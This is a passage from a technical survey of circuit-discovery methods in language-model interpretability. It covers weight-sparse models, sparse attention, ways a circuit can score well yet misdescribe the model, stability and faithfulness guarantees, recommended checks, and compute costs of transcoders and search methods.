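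The main components of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by reading the weights, without any examples of the task. They think this would be hard for their other two circuits. They chose all three because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

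Another circuit determines whether to close one or two square brackets. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 80 tokens they give 0.025, which is lower than the 0.05 from one open bracket among 20. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

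This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score on the original task, because the researchers used the circuit to predict the full model's behavior on new inputs.

### Testing weights one at a time

A readable circuit for one task doesn't show that its weights have the same role elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by setting one MLP weight at a time to zero and recording where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule describing those places. A rule counted as a good description only if, on new text, keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved at least 75% of the weight's effect, and keeping it only where the rule didn't apply preserved at most 25%.

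| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, the rate rose to about a quarter for the weights with the largest effects. Sparse training helped, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. The test also checks only descriptions of when a weight matters, which may not explain what the weight contributes.

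### The cost, and bridges to existing models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

To study an existing dense model, they trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention block and MLP. A bridge translates dense activations into sparse ones and back. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training has two aims:

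- The translations should be accurate in both directions.
- If a run starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other, it should end with the dense model's predictions.

A bridge works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. Unlike ordinary SAE features, these have readable weights between them. But the translation is imperfect, so it reintroduces reconstruction error.

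The team tested bridges on two tasks in a four-layer dense model by changing one channel in the sparse model and transferring the change across a bridge. Changing the channel for quotation mark type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change made it more likely to put a colon after "return True", as it would after "while True", but the effect was weaker. These results show that the channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that it computes its answer with the same circuit as the sparse model.

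### Making only the attention sparse

A cheaper option is to start from an existing model and reduce only the number of connections between tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* does this with a gate for each pair of tokens in each head. The gate is either 0 or 1, and it multiplies the ordinary attention weight. The probability that it is open depends on the same query and key vectors that the head already uses. Training then tries to

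minimise the expected number of open gates
while keeping the loss at or below a chosen target.

The penalty becomes stronger when the loss is below the target and weaker when it is above. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its token-to-token connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with target losses only slightly higher than the original losses (3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo). For OLMo, the researchers trained only a small LoRA update, which is much more practical for a large model than weight-sparse training from scratch.

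They then ranked heads and edges by activation patching and counted how many it took to explain 90% of the logit difference. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the retrained GPT-2 needed nine heads instead of 61. Across the main tasks, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

This method leaves the weight matrices dense, so it doesn't make individual weights readable or separate the features inside an MLP. It complements transcoders by simplifying attention, which they leave unchanged. With most gates closed, finding which heads carry the edges in an attribution graph took minutes instead of hours.

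## How a circuit can score well and still misdescribe the model

Suppose a model's output is the sum of three components, which contribute 1, +5 and −5 on every prompt in a test:

| Components removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Only the +5 component | −4 |
| Only the −5 component | 6 |
| Both of these | 1 |
| Only the first component | 0 |

A search for the smallest circuit drops the components that contribute +5 and −5, because the output is still 1 without them. The remaining circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, both perfect scores, but it leaves out the two components with the largest effects. If these components contribute +5 and −2 on a new prompt, the model's output is 4 but the circuit's is still 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count two components as important if removing both is harmless but removing only one is not.

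A search can also raise its score by breaking a cancellation. Keeping the +5 component and dropping the −5 one gives an output of 6, which looks like an improvement if the aim is a high score. A large network has a huge number of such combinations. Because components may interact, a complete causal account would have to test every subset of them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that this takes 2ⁿ forward passes for n components, or over a billion for 30. An optimiser can score well by finding just one subset that gives the right answers, and there are too many subsets for a researcher to check them all.

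### Circuits that pruning creates

In February 2026, Drori tested the pruning method that Gao and colleagues had used on weight-sparse transformers. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and looked for the circuits behind three tasks. In one task, the model reads a clause such as "when Rita" followed by an action, and has to continue with "he" or "she". As Gao and colleagues had found, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss, and the circuits looked readable.

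Drori then changed the pronoun task into a nonsense version in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit, with only about 30 nodes, that typically gave the right word a probability above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is still some evidence of whether a task is real. But a 30-node circuit is small by most standards, and this one performs a task that the model had no reason to learn.

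Comparing the circuits for the real tasks with the full model revealed other mismatches:

- **A missing attention pattern.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name. In the pronoun circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because the circuit keeps only parts of the head that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.
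- **Nodes with new roles.** One node is negative on women's names in the circuit but positive on men's names in the full model. Another separates questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

A third test used a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every prompt used for pruning paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, and the full model was right on 81% of such prompts. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they used a rule that the model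 doesn't rely on.

Normalisation explains why some circuits are so small. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the residual stream has a length of 100. After normalisation, they contribute 10/100 = 0.1 in total. A circuit with only two of these nodes but a stream of length 10 gets 2/10 = 0.2, so it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. When Drori fixed the normalisation scales at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scales improved results on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but made them worse in the smaller one.

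Drori mostly used zero ablation in this work because it usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues, but later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful. The experiments also test the pruning method, not sparse training itself. But the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues correctly predicted mistakes on new inputs, which is evidence that some pruned circuits do describe the model.

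Drori also cites earlier studies in which masking networks with random weights produced good results on vision tasks. One commenter on the work objected that finding a usable screw in a big enough heap of random metal wouldn't make the shape of real screws uninformative. That is fair, but researchers still can't use a low task loss to distinguish structure the model learned from structure the mask found by chance.

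### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem in a dense model split into weight subcomponents. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents responsible, they kept the decomposition fixed and learned new importance values for this one prediction. They trained these values to give "her" a high probability, with a penalty on importance to keep as few subcomponents as possible.

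They did this in two ways. In the first, every subcomponent with an importance of 0 was completely off, as in an ordinary circuit test. This left six subcomponents. In the second, they used random and adversarial settings, as in VPD's original training, so the unimportant subcomponents could be partly or fully on. This left 150. The table gives the probability of "her" for both graphs:

| Subcomponents outside the graph | 6-node graph | 150-node graph |
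|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random settings | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial settings | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two sensible pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. But they don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words, and when those parts are off, nothing competes with "her". The 150-node graph includes much more of what the prediction depends on, although a fall from 0.586 to 0.443 suggests it is still incomplete.

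Less demanding tests would have missed the problem. The same six subcomponents again predicted "her" when the prompt was about a "lady" instead of a princess. Random settings weren't enough either. The team used them to find a third graph, with 14 subcomponents, which also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial settings.

A second example compares these tests with an ordinary ablation of the full model. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of second-layer attention subcomponents from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so the group clearly matters. In the usual test, where everything outside the graph is off, removing the same group from a 158-node graph leaves the probability at about 1, which wrongly suggests that the group doesn't matter. Under adversarial settings, the same removal lowers the probability to 0.021, which agrees with the full-model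 ablation.

Robustness also matters when combining circuits. Suppose the circuit for one prompt omits both the +5 and −5 components, while the circuit for another prompt needs the +5 component. Combining the two circuits changes the first prompt's output from 1 to 6. This would not happen if the first circuit were robust to adding back any combination of the components it omits.

### Why the adversary needs limits

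A network in superposition can have many circuits that are idle on a given prompt but still add a little noise. If 1,000 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.3 in either direction. An adversary that can remove any of them could remove only the negative ones, which would leave a total of about 5. This could change the answer even if the researcher had correctly identified every circuit the model uses.

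Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same settings across a batch of text when they evaluate a whole decomposition. The noise differs from prompt to prompt, so settings that exploit it on one prompt have little effect on the others. The same settings can do damage throughout the batch only if there is a systematic flaw, such as a pair of components that always cancel.

The princess test used only one prompt, so this restriction couldn't help there. The adversary was limited to four optimisation steps, but some of the drop to below 0.0005 may still come from noise. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest a decomposition should at least survive the ablations people are likely to perform when studying or editing the model.

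### Circuits ranked by gradients

Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects any method that looks for a small set of nodes by masking the rest without an adversary. Edge Pruning is one such method. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is less exposed because it scores each edge separately. In the opening example, it would give the +5 and −5 components equally large scores and keep both. But a researcher who compares several circuits and reports the one with the best faithfulness reintroduces selection.

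Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how reliable that choice is. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a method that learns an edge mask, Edge-SP, up to 30 times each on four language tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than. They then compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the better KL score on one set of prompts also matched the model's answers better on another set. (On Greater-Than, they measured correct answers instead.)

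The table gives the share of pairs in which the KL score favoured the worse circuit. The figures in brackets are the average difference between the two circuits in those cases, in percentage points:

| Method | KL score with resampling | With mean ablation | With zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
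| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Most of the differences are small, so a researcher who picks the wrong circuit using resampling usually loses little. The comparison also favours resampling, because the second test always used it. That test ablates everything outside the circuit, so it can't show which circuit better describes the intact model.

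Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to the replaced activations, which give the circuit's components inputs that they wouldn't normally receive. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the correction held on new prompts. Some of these successes aren't surprising, because the team tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and the largest sets restored the inputs of about 80% of the eligible nodes. Stronger evidence comes from the 60 cases where restoring about 5% was enough.

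A good average score can also hide the prompts that the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often IOI circuits in GPT-2 small chose the same name as the model. With mean ablation, four circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of its correct answers but far fewer of its errors:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 0.96 | 15.2% |
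| ACDC | 1.17 | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 11.4% |

The model made only 225 errors on one set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit can miss nearly all of them with little effect on its average score. A circuit can also miss many errors when they are common. On a set of science questions where the model was wrong 38% of the time, a circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors. Some of the gaps on science questions shrank when the researchers compared right and wrong answers that the model had chosen with similar confidence.

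The manual IOI circuit explains how the model finds the right name but leaves out much of what causes its errors. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points.

Gradient rankings can also miss individual connections, including inhibitory ones, which suppress activity. *FlyHack* (2026) compared these rankings with exhaustive ablation of single connections in a model of a fly's visual system, using 20 combinations of model and behaviour. In total, 72 connections that ablation ranked in the top 20 were missing from EAP's top 40, and 127 were missing from the top 40 of integrated gradients. About half of the missing connections were inhibitory. This network is very different from a transformer, but omitting inhibitory connections can make a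 circuit perform better than the model it should explain.

### Circuits traced from weights

Attribution graphs also avoid the simplest form of the cancellation problem. The usual method for pruning them ranks nodes by the absolute size of their influence and doesn't search for a set that gives the right answer, so it would keep both the +5 and −5 components. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits for this reason, but didn't test them.

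The larger risk is in the features, because training can produce a replacement model that computes the same outputs differently, as with the cross-layer transcoder that merged two steps into one. Changing a feature in the original model provides more evidence than matching outputs, but the feature still comes from the transcoder, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

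In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a model's weights and built attribution graphs with a transcoder trained before the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but graph completeness fell by only about 0.06. The researchers attribute the gap to error nodes, which absorb what the transcoder can no longer represent. Someone who checked only graph completeness could therefore miss that the features no longer fit the model.

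Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, like the error in a transcoder's output. They argue that a replacement model should also respond to changes as the original does. Adversarial ablation is a demanding test of this. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to graphs of weight subcomponents, so their results don't show how graphs built from transcoders would do.

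### Circuits that change with the input

Even a faithful circuit may describe only the prompts used to find it. The evidence conflicts on how often different circuits mean that the model uses different mechanisms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words were in a copying task, where the model reads "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by frequency, added a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models. Circuits from different bands had different edges, and rare words gave larger circuits. But edges found with one band also helped with the others, so the circuits were less specialised than these differences suggested. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

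The tests could have missed very small effects, but they detected a real difference in a control experiment. The team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised answer after another. In six models where ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the circuits differed in both structure and function.

The same study found that a common shortcut inflates scores. Some tests keep every outgoing edge of any node that sends at least one edge in the circuit, instead of only the edges that the search selected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also hid the differences between the circuits, because much of the accuracy came from the extra edges.

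By contrast, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that circuits differ with sentence structure. When they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They argue that one circuit may never cover a task because people can phrase it in endless ways. Sparse training didn't clearly solve the problem.

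The two studies varied different things, so both could be right. But Wu and colleagues rely largely on overlap, which was misleading in the copying experiment. Franco and colleagues' IOI results are stronger evidence that prompt structure matters, because they show that different signals lead the same head to the right name.

Some variation comes from the search method. Instead of using an activation's total change and average gradient, as EAP-IG does, Wu and colleagues multiply the gradient at each step of the path between two prompts by the change in the activation during that step:

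score = Σₖ gradientₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose the gradient is 4 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, and the activation rises from 0 to 1 only in the second half. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. The new method, CEAP, multiplies the change by the gradient within each half and adds the results. This gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, because the activation changes only where the gradient is 0. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on different samples of prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

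### Guarantees about stability and faithfulness

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, can guarantee that small changes to the set of prompts won't change a circuit. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Run the search on each dataset.
3. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if the search rejects it in more than a share τ. Otherwise, make no decision about it.

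Each inclusion or exclusion then holds, with high statistical confidence, for any dataset that differs from the original by at most

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

insertions, deletions or substitutions, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4, but each run sees only about a tenth of the prompts. Applied to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, the method gave circuits with up to 80% fewer edges at the same or higher accuracy. It doesn't guarantee that they are faithful, though. If a search drops the +5 and −5 components every time, the vote to exclude them is unanimous.

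Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove guarantees closer to faithfulness. They combine a network and its circuit into one larger network and use verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs. One guarantee covers every input within a small distance of chosen examples. Another covers every replacement value the ablated parts could take on inputs in a chosen region, so it doesn't depend on a few sampled ablations.

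They tested the method on small image classifiers. These are the results for the guarantee about inputs:

| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that passed | Time, ordinary search | Time, search with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

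All the circuits from the search with proof passed, and they were only slightly larger on average. But current verification software can't handle leading models, so this search isn't yet an option for large language models.

Hadad and colleagues also show why "smallest circuit" needs a careful definition. In one example, removing any single part of a three-part circuit breaks it, but removing a particular pair doesn't, because those two parts always cancel. Hadad and colleagues treat the three-part circuit as larger than necessary, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues would count the cancelling parts as important. The remaining one-part circuit predicts the output correctly but doesn't describe everything the network computes. It would fail a stricter test in which the replacement values for the two removed parts vary independently.

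### Checks to run

Several of these problems show up in fairly simple tests, such as comparing the circuit with a random control. The random set has to come from the right layers, because one from the wrong layers is too easy to beat. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a random set with the same number of features in each layer as the set under test.

| Check | How to run it |
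|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Include new templates, prompts that break accidental patterns in the search data, and prompts that the model gets wrong. |
| Several seeds | Repeat the search with different starting points and samples of prompts. Test each circuit on the others' prompts, and keep the edges that most runs select. |
| Exact edges | Ablate every edge that the search didn't select, including other edges from the same nodes. |
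| Original activations | Check that each node responds to the same things in the circuit as in the full model. |
| Frozen normalisation | Use the full model's scales when running the circuit, and report the score with and without them. |
| Random control | Compare the circuit with random sets of the same size and the same spread across layers. |
| Nonsense control | Run the same search for an answer that the model wouldn't give, and compare the size and score of the result. |
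| Partial ablations | Leave random combinations of the excluded units partly on. Then use gradient ascent to look for a harmful combination, with the same settings for all prompts. |

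## Counting the full cost and choosing a method

Most of the checks above require more runs of the model, and some require repeating the whole search, so a realistic budget covers several searches. It also has to cover training any dictionary, writing prompts and working out what the nodes do, which published run times usually leave out.

### What each method requires

The table sorts the work by how often it has to be repeated. A "no" in the last column means that finding the circuit doesn't require matched prompts, although some ways of testing it do.

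| Method | Once per model | Per task | Per prompt or pair | Memory | Human work | Matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge patching, ACDC | Nothing | Choosing a threshold | One forward pass per edge | Stored activations | Writing pairs, interpreting heads | Yes |
| EAP, RelP | Nothing | Ranking edges | Two forward passes, one backward | Activations and gradients | Writing pairs, interpreting heads | Yes |
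| EAP-IG | Nothing | Ranking edges | About five forward and backward passes | Activations and gradients | Writing pairs, interpreting heads | Yes |
| Edge Pruning | Nothing | Training a mask (about 50 minutes for GPT-2 small) | Part of training | High, because it stores every unit's output separately | Writing pairs, interpreting heads | Yes |
| Spectral Circuit Analysis | Nothing | Comparing gradients | Forward and backward passes on five paraphrases | 130 GB of RAM and disk for GPT-2 small | Setting rules for paraphrases | Only for testing |
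| Neuron circuits | Nothing | Ranking neurons | One or two forward passes, one backward | Activations and gradients | Labelling neurons | Optional |
| SAE feature circuits | Training SAEs | Ranking features | About ten forward and backward passes | Model plus SAEs | Labelling features | Usually |
| Transcoder weight graph | Training transcoders, multiplying weights | Filtering edges | None, unless activations filter the edges | 174 GB of weights for Gemma 2 2B | Sifting billions of edges | No |
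| Attribution graph | Training transcoders | Comparing graphs | Up to one backward pass per active feature | Model plus transcoders | Grouping and labelling features | Only to explain inactive features |
| ACC++ | One SVD per head | Choosing a threshold | One forward pass, then gradients for each attention decision | Stored activations | Checking labels | No |
| SVD of MLP weights | One SVD per matrix | Choosing a target token | One forward pass, plus tests | Factors of each matrix | Interpreting dense directions | No |
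| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Factorising each matrix | Scoring units | One forward and one backward pass | Factors of each matrix | Labelling units | No |
| VPD | 13 billion tokens of training for a 67-million-parameter model | Optional search for a smaller graph | One forward pass, plus gradients for edges | A second network eight times the model's size | Labelling subcomponents | No |
| Weight-sparse model | 100–1,000 times a dense model's training | Training a mask | Part of training | A second model, plus bridges if linked to a dense one | About a day per circuit | No |
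| Sparse attention | Retraining the model | Ranking heads and edges | Patching runs | A modified copy of the model | Writing pairs, interpreting heads | Yes |
| Graph Circuit Learning (below) | Training a predictor, shared across models | Running the predictor | Similar to EAP | Activations and gradients | Writing pairs, supplying known circuits | Yes |

### Patching compared with gradients

Patching every edge in GPT-2 small on 100 prompt pairs takes 3.2 million forward passes. EAP takes the equivalent of four per pair, or 400 in total, about one eight-thousandth as many.

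The gap in measured running time is smaller than the gap in passes. Seth and colleagues ran both methods on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small using CircuitKIT, their library for finding, testing and applying circuits. EAP took 66 seconds and ACDC took 3,322, about 50 times as long. Those times include two tests of each finished circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues timed the search and found that ACDC took about 900 times as long as EAP. A count of passes leaves out fixed overhead such as loading data, which probably takes up much of a run that lasts only a minute.

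### Multiplying every pair of features

The same kind of count works for the weight graph of Gemma 2 2B. The model's 26 layers form 325 pairs. With the public transcoders that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists, each pair has 16,384² virtual weights, so the graph has 87 billion. Each weight takes 2,304 multiply-adds to compute, for a total of 2.0 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds. The model has 2.6 billion parameters, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), and running it takes about one multiply-add per parameter per token. Computing the whole graph therefore takes as much computation as running the model on about 77,000 tokens.

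For comparison, EAP on 100 prompt pairs of 20 tokens each takes as much computation as running the model on 8,000 tokens. Computing the complete weight graph therefore takes about as much computation as running EAP on ten tasks, and the same graph can be reused for further tasks.

The multiplication produces too many virtual weights for a person to inspect. Looking at one per second would take about 2,800 years, and keeping only the largest 0.1% would still leave 87 million. Filtering out interference can also take far more computation than the multiplication. In the one-layer model described earlier, measuring which virtual weights affect predictions took about 537 million tokens of activations.

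### What a dictionary costs to train

The multiplication is also tiny compared with training the transcoders. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives a formula for a set of ordinary transcoders:

training operations ≈ 2ND + 6PD

N is the number of parameters in the model, P is the number in the transcoders and D is the number of training tokens. The first term counts the operations needed to run the model and collect activations, and the second counts those needed to train the transcoders. The paper's example uses a model with 7.6 billion parameters and 380 million training tokens. The total is 9.5 × 10¹⁸ operations with about 8,000 features per layer, and 2.1 × 10¹⁹ with 32,000.

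For the Gemma 2 2B transcoders above, P is about 2 billion. Training them on 380 million tokens would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about 16,000 times as many as computing all the virtual weights would take.

These are training costs for particular dictionaries, in hours on one GPU:

| Dictionary | Model | GPU time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder for one layer | GPT-2 small | 0.5 A100-hours | Dunefsky and colleagues |
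| Transcoder for one layer | Pythia-1.4B | 3.5 A100-hours | Dunefsky and colleagues |
| Transcoder for one layer | Gemma 3 4B | 3 H200-hours | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Five sets of transcoders for all layers | Gemma 3 4B | 140 H200-hours | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Cross-layer transcoder | GPT-2 | 40.5 H100-hours | *CLT-Forge* |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 1 million features | Llama 3.2 1B | 141 H100-hours | *CLT-Forge* |
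| Cross-layer transcoder, 2 million features | Gemma 2 2B | 210 H100-hours (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 5 million features | Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 H100-hours (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |

Cross-layer transcoders take so much computation because each feature has a separate set of output weights for every layer it writes to. The estimate for Gemma 2 2B implies a transcoder with about 65 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the model. Ordinary transcoders with the same number of features would have about a seventh as many parameters as the cross-layer transcoder. But Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders performed as well as ordinary ones or better, because they need fewer features for a given level of performance.

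Their two estimates assume that the GPUs run at 50% efficiency, which may be hard to achieve. By the same arithmetic, the Llama transcoder in *CLT-Forge* should have taken about 20 H100-hours, one-seventh of the actual time. Its training activations would have filled about 20 terabytes of disk. Compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes but introduced an error of 12.5% in the stored activations. The library can instead recompute activations as needed, which saves disk space but takes longer if training reuses the same text.

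A method's total computation includes failed and exploratory runs. Dunefsky and colleagues used about six A100-hours in total to train 12 transcoders, one for each layer of GPT-2 small. Before that, they did about 200 training runs to choose settings, and used none of the results in the paper. At half an hour each, those runs would have taken about 100 hours. The circuit case studies took very little computation in comparison.

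Using a public dictionary avoids the need to train one. *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes free transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, although at the same sparsity they increased the model's loss more than the collection's SAEs for MLP outputs did. In October 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reported no known public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Pythia-70M. Neurons can be used instead in any of these models, and Arora and colleagues trace circuits through them with no extra training.

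### When a one-off cost pays off

Suppose a dictionary costs D to train and saves an amount s on each task. It pays for itself once the number of tasks is greater than

D / s

If s is zero or negative, it never does.

GPT-2 small has measured costs for all the parts of an example. The cross-layer transcoder took 40.5 H100-hours. Suppose each task then needs 20 attribution graphs at ten seconds each, or 0.06 hours in total. With 200 prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues needed 5.2 hours for ACDC and 21 seconds for EAP on the same type of GPU. The totals in H100-hours would be:

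| Method | 1 task | 10 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 | 52 | 5,200 |
| Cross-layer transcoder and graphs | 40.6 | 41.1 | 96 |
| EAP | 0.006 | 0.06 | 5.8 |

Compared with ACDC, the transcoder saves 5.14 hours per task and recovers its upfront time on the eighth task. Compared with EAP, it never recovers that time, because building 20 graphs takes longer than one EAP search. Even if building the graphs took no time, the transcoder would need about 7,000 tasks to break even with EAP.

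A dictionary is therefore worth its cost only if it has some other benefit, such as giving people nodes they can read or removing the need for matched prompts. These benefits can be worth far more than the GPU time. If an hour of a researcher's work costs as much as 20 GPU-hours, saving just over two hours of work on the first task would cover the cost of the transcoder. Savings of that size are plausible, since Gao and colleagues needed about a day to interpret each circuit in their sparse models. But people also have to label and group dictionary features, so a dictionary may not save any time.

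D should include the exploratory runs as well as the final one. If the dictionary is public, the number of tasks includes everyone's tasks. A group that wouldn't use a dictionary often enough to justify training it may still benefit from one that somebody else has released.

### Training one search for many tasks

Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), from August 2026, spreads the cost of searching across tasks and models. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a graph neural network, a network that passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. It works as follows:

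1. Take small transformers whose circuits the researchers know because they trained them to imitate known programs.
2. Run each one on clean and corrupted prompts, and record activations and gradients for every edge.
3. Train the graph network to separate the circuit's edges from the rest, letting it combine information from neighbouring edges.
4. Apply the trained network to a new model and task.

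The third step matters because EAP scores each edge separately, but the effect of one edge can depend on another, as in the AND and OR gates.

The team trained GCL on 25 combinations of model and task and tested it on 16 others. In a typical test case, GCL had about a 0.95 chance of scoring a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit. Without information from neighbouring edges, this fell to 0.93. EAP-IG did slightly better than GCL on this measure.

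The measure is lenient, though, because only about 6% of the edges in a typical test case belong to the circuit. A method can rank most of the other edges low and still put many wrong ones at the top. The differences are clearer when each method may select no more edges than the true circuit has. The first two columns below give medians, and the last gives the average CMD, MIB's measure of distance from the full model, where 0 is best:

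| Method | Selected edges that are correct | Circuit edges found | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | 53% | 46% | 0.18 |
| EAP | 60% | 59% | 0.17 |
| EAP-IG | 58% | 58% | 0.05 |
| ACDC | 71% | 56% | 0.04 |

GCL also doesn't save computation compared with EAP, and Tan and colleagues don't claim that it does. For each new task, it needs matched prompts and a similar number of passes through the model, plus a run of the predictor. GCL needs less computation per task than ACDC or mask training, so with enough tasks it could use less in total than those methods.

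Known circuits are also hard to obtain. The team tried to make 30 new training and test cases but could use only eight, mostly because the other models didn't reproduce their programs accurately enough. The largest graph in the test had 1,520 edges, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-2 small. It isn't yet clear whether a predictor trained on such models would work on ordinary language models.

### Reducing the work around the search

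CircuitKIT is meant to reduce the human work of preparing data and connecting software. It offers 13 search methods through one interface. Eleven need matched prompts, while IBCircuit and CD-T need only clean ones. IBCircuit learns a mask that keeps task performance while limiting how much information gets through. CD-T splits each activation into the part that comes from a chosen component and the rest, and follows both through the network.

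Seth and colleagues compared the six methods that they had tested most widely, using 256 IOI prompts to find each circuit and 256 to test it. The last column shows how many of 15 heads from the manual circuit were among each method's top 15 units:

| Method | Search and testing time | Matched prompts | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 25 seconds | No | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 63 seconds | No | 5 |
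| EAP | 66 seconds | Yes | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 87 seconds | Yes | 9 |
| EAP-GP (EAP-IG with an adaptive path) | 140 seconds | Yes | 10 |
| ACDC | 55 minutes | Yes | 2 |

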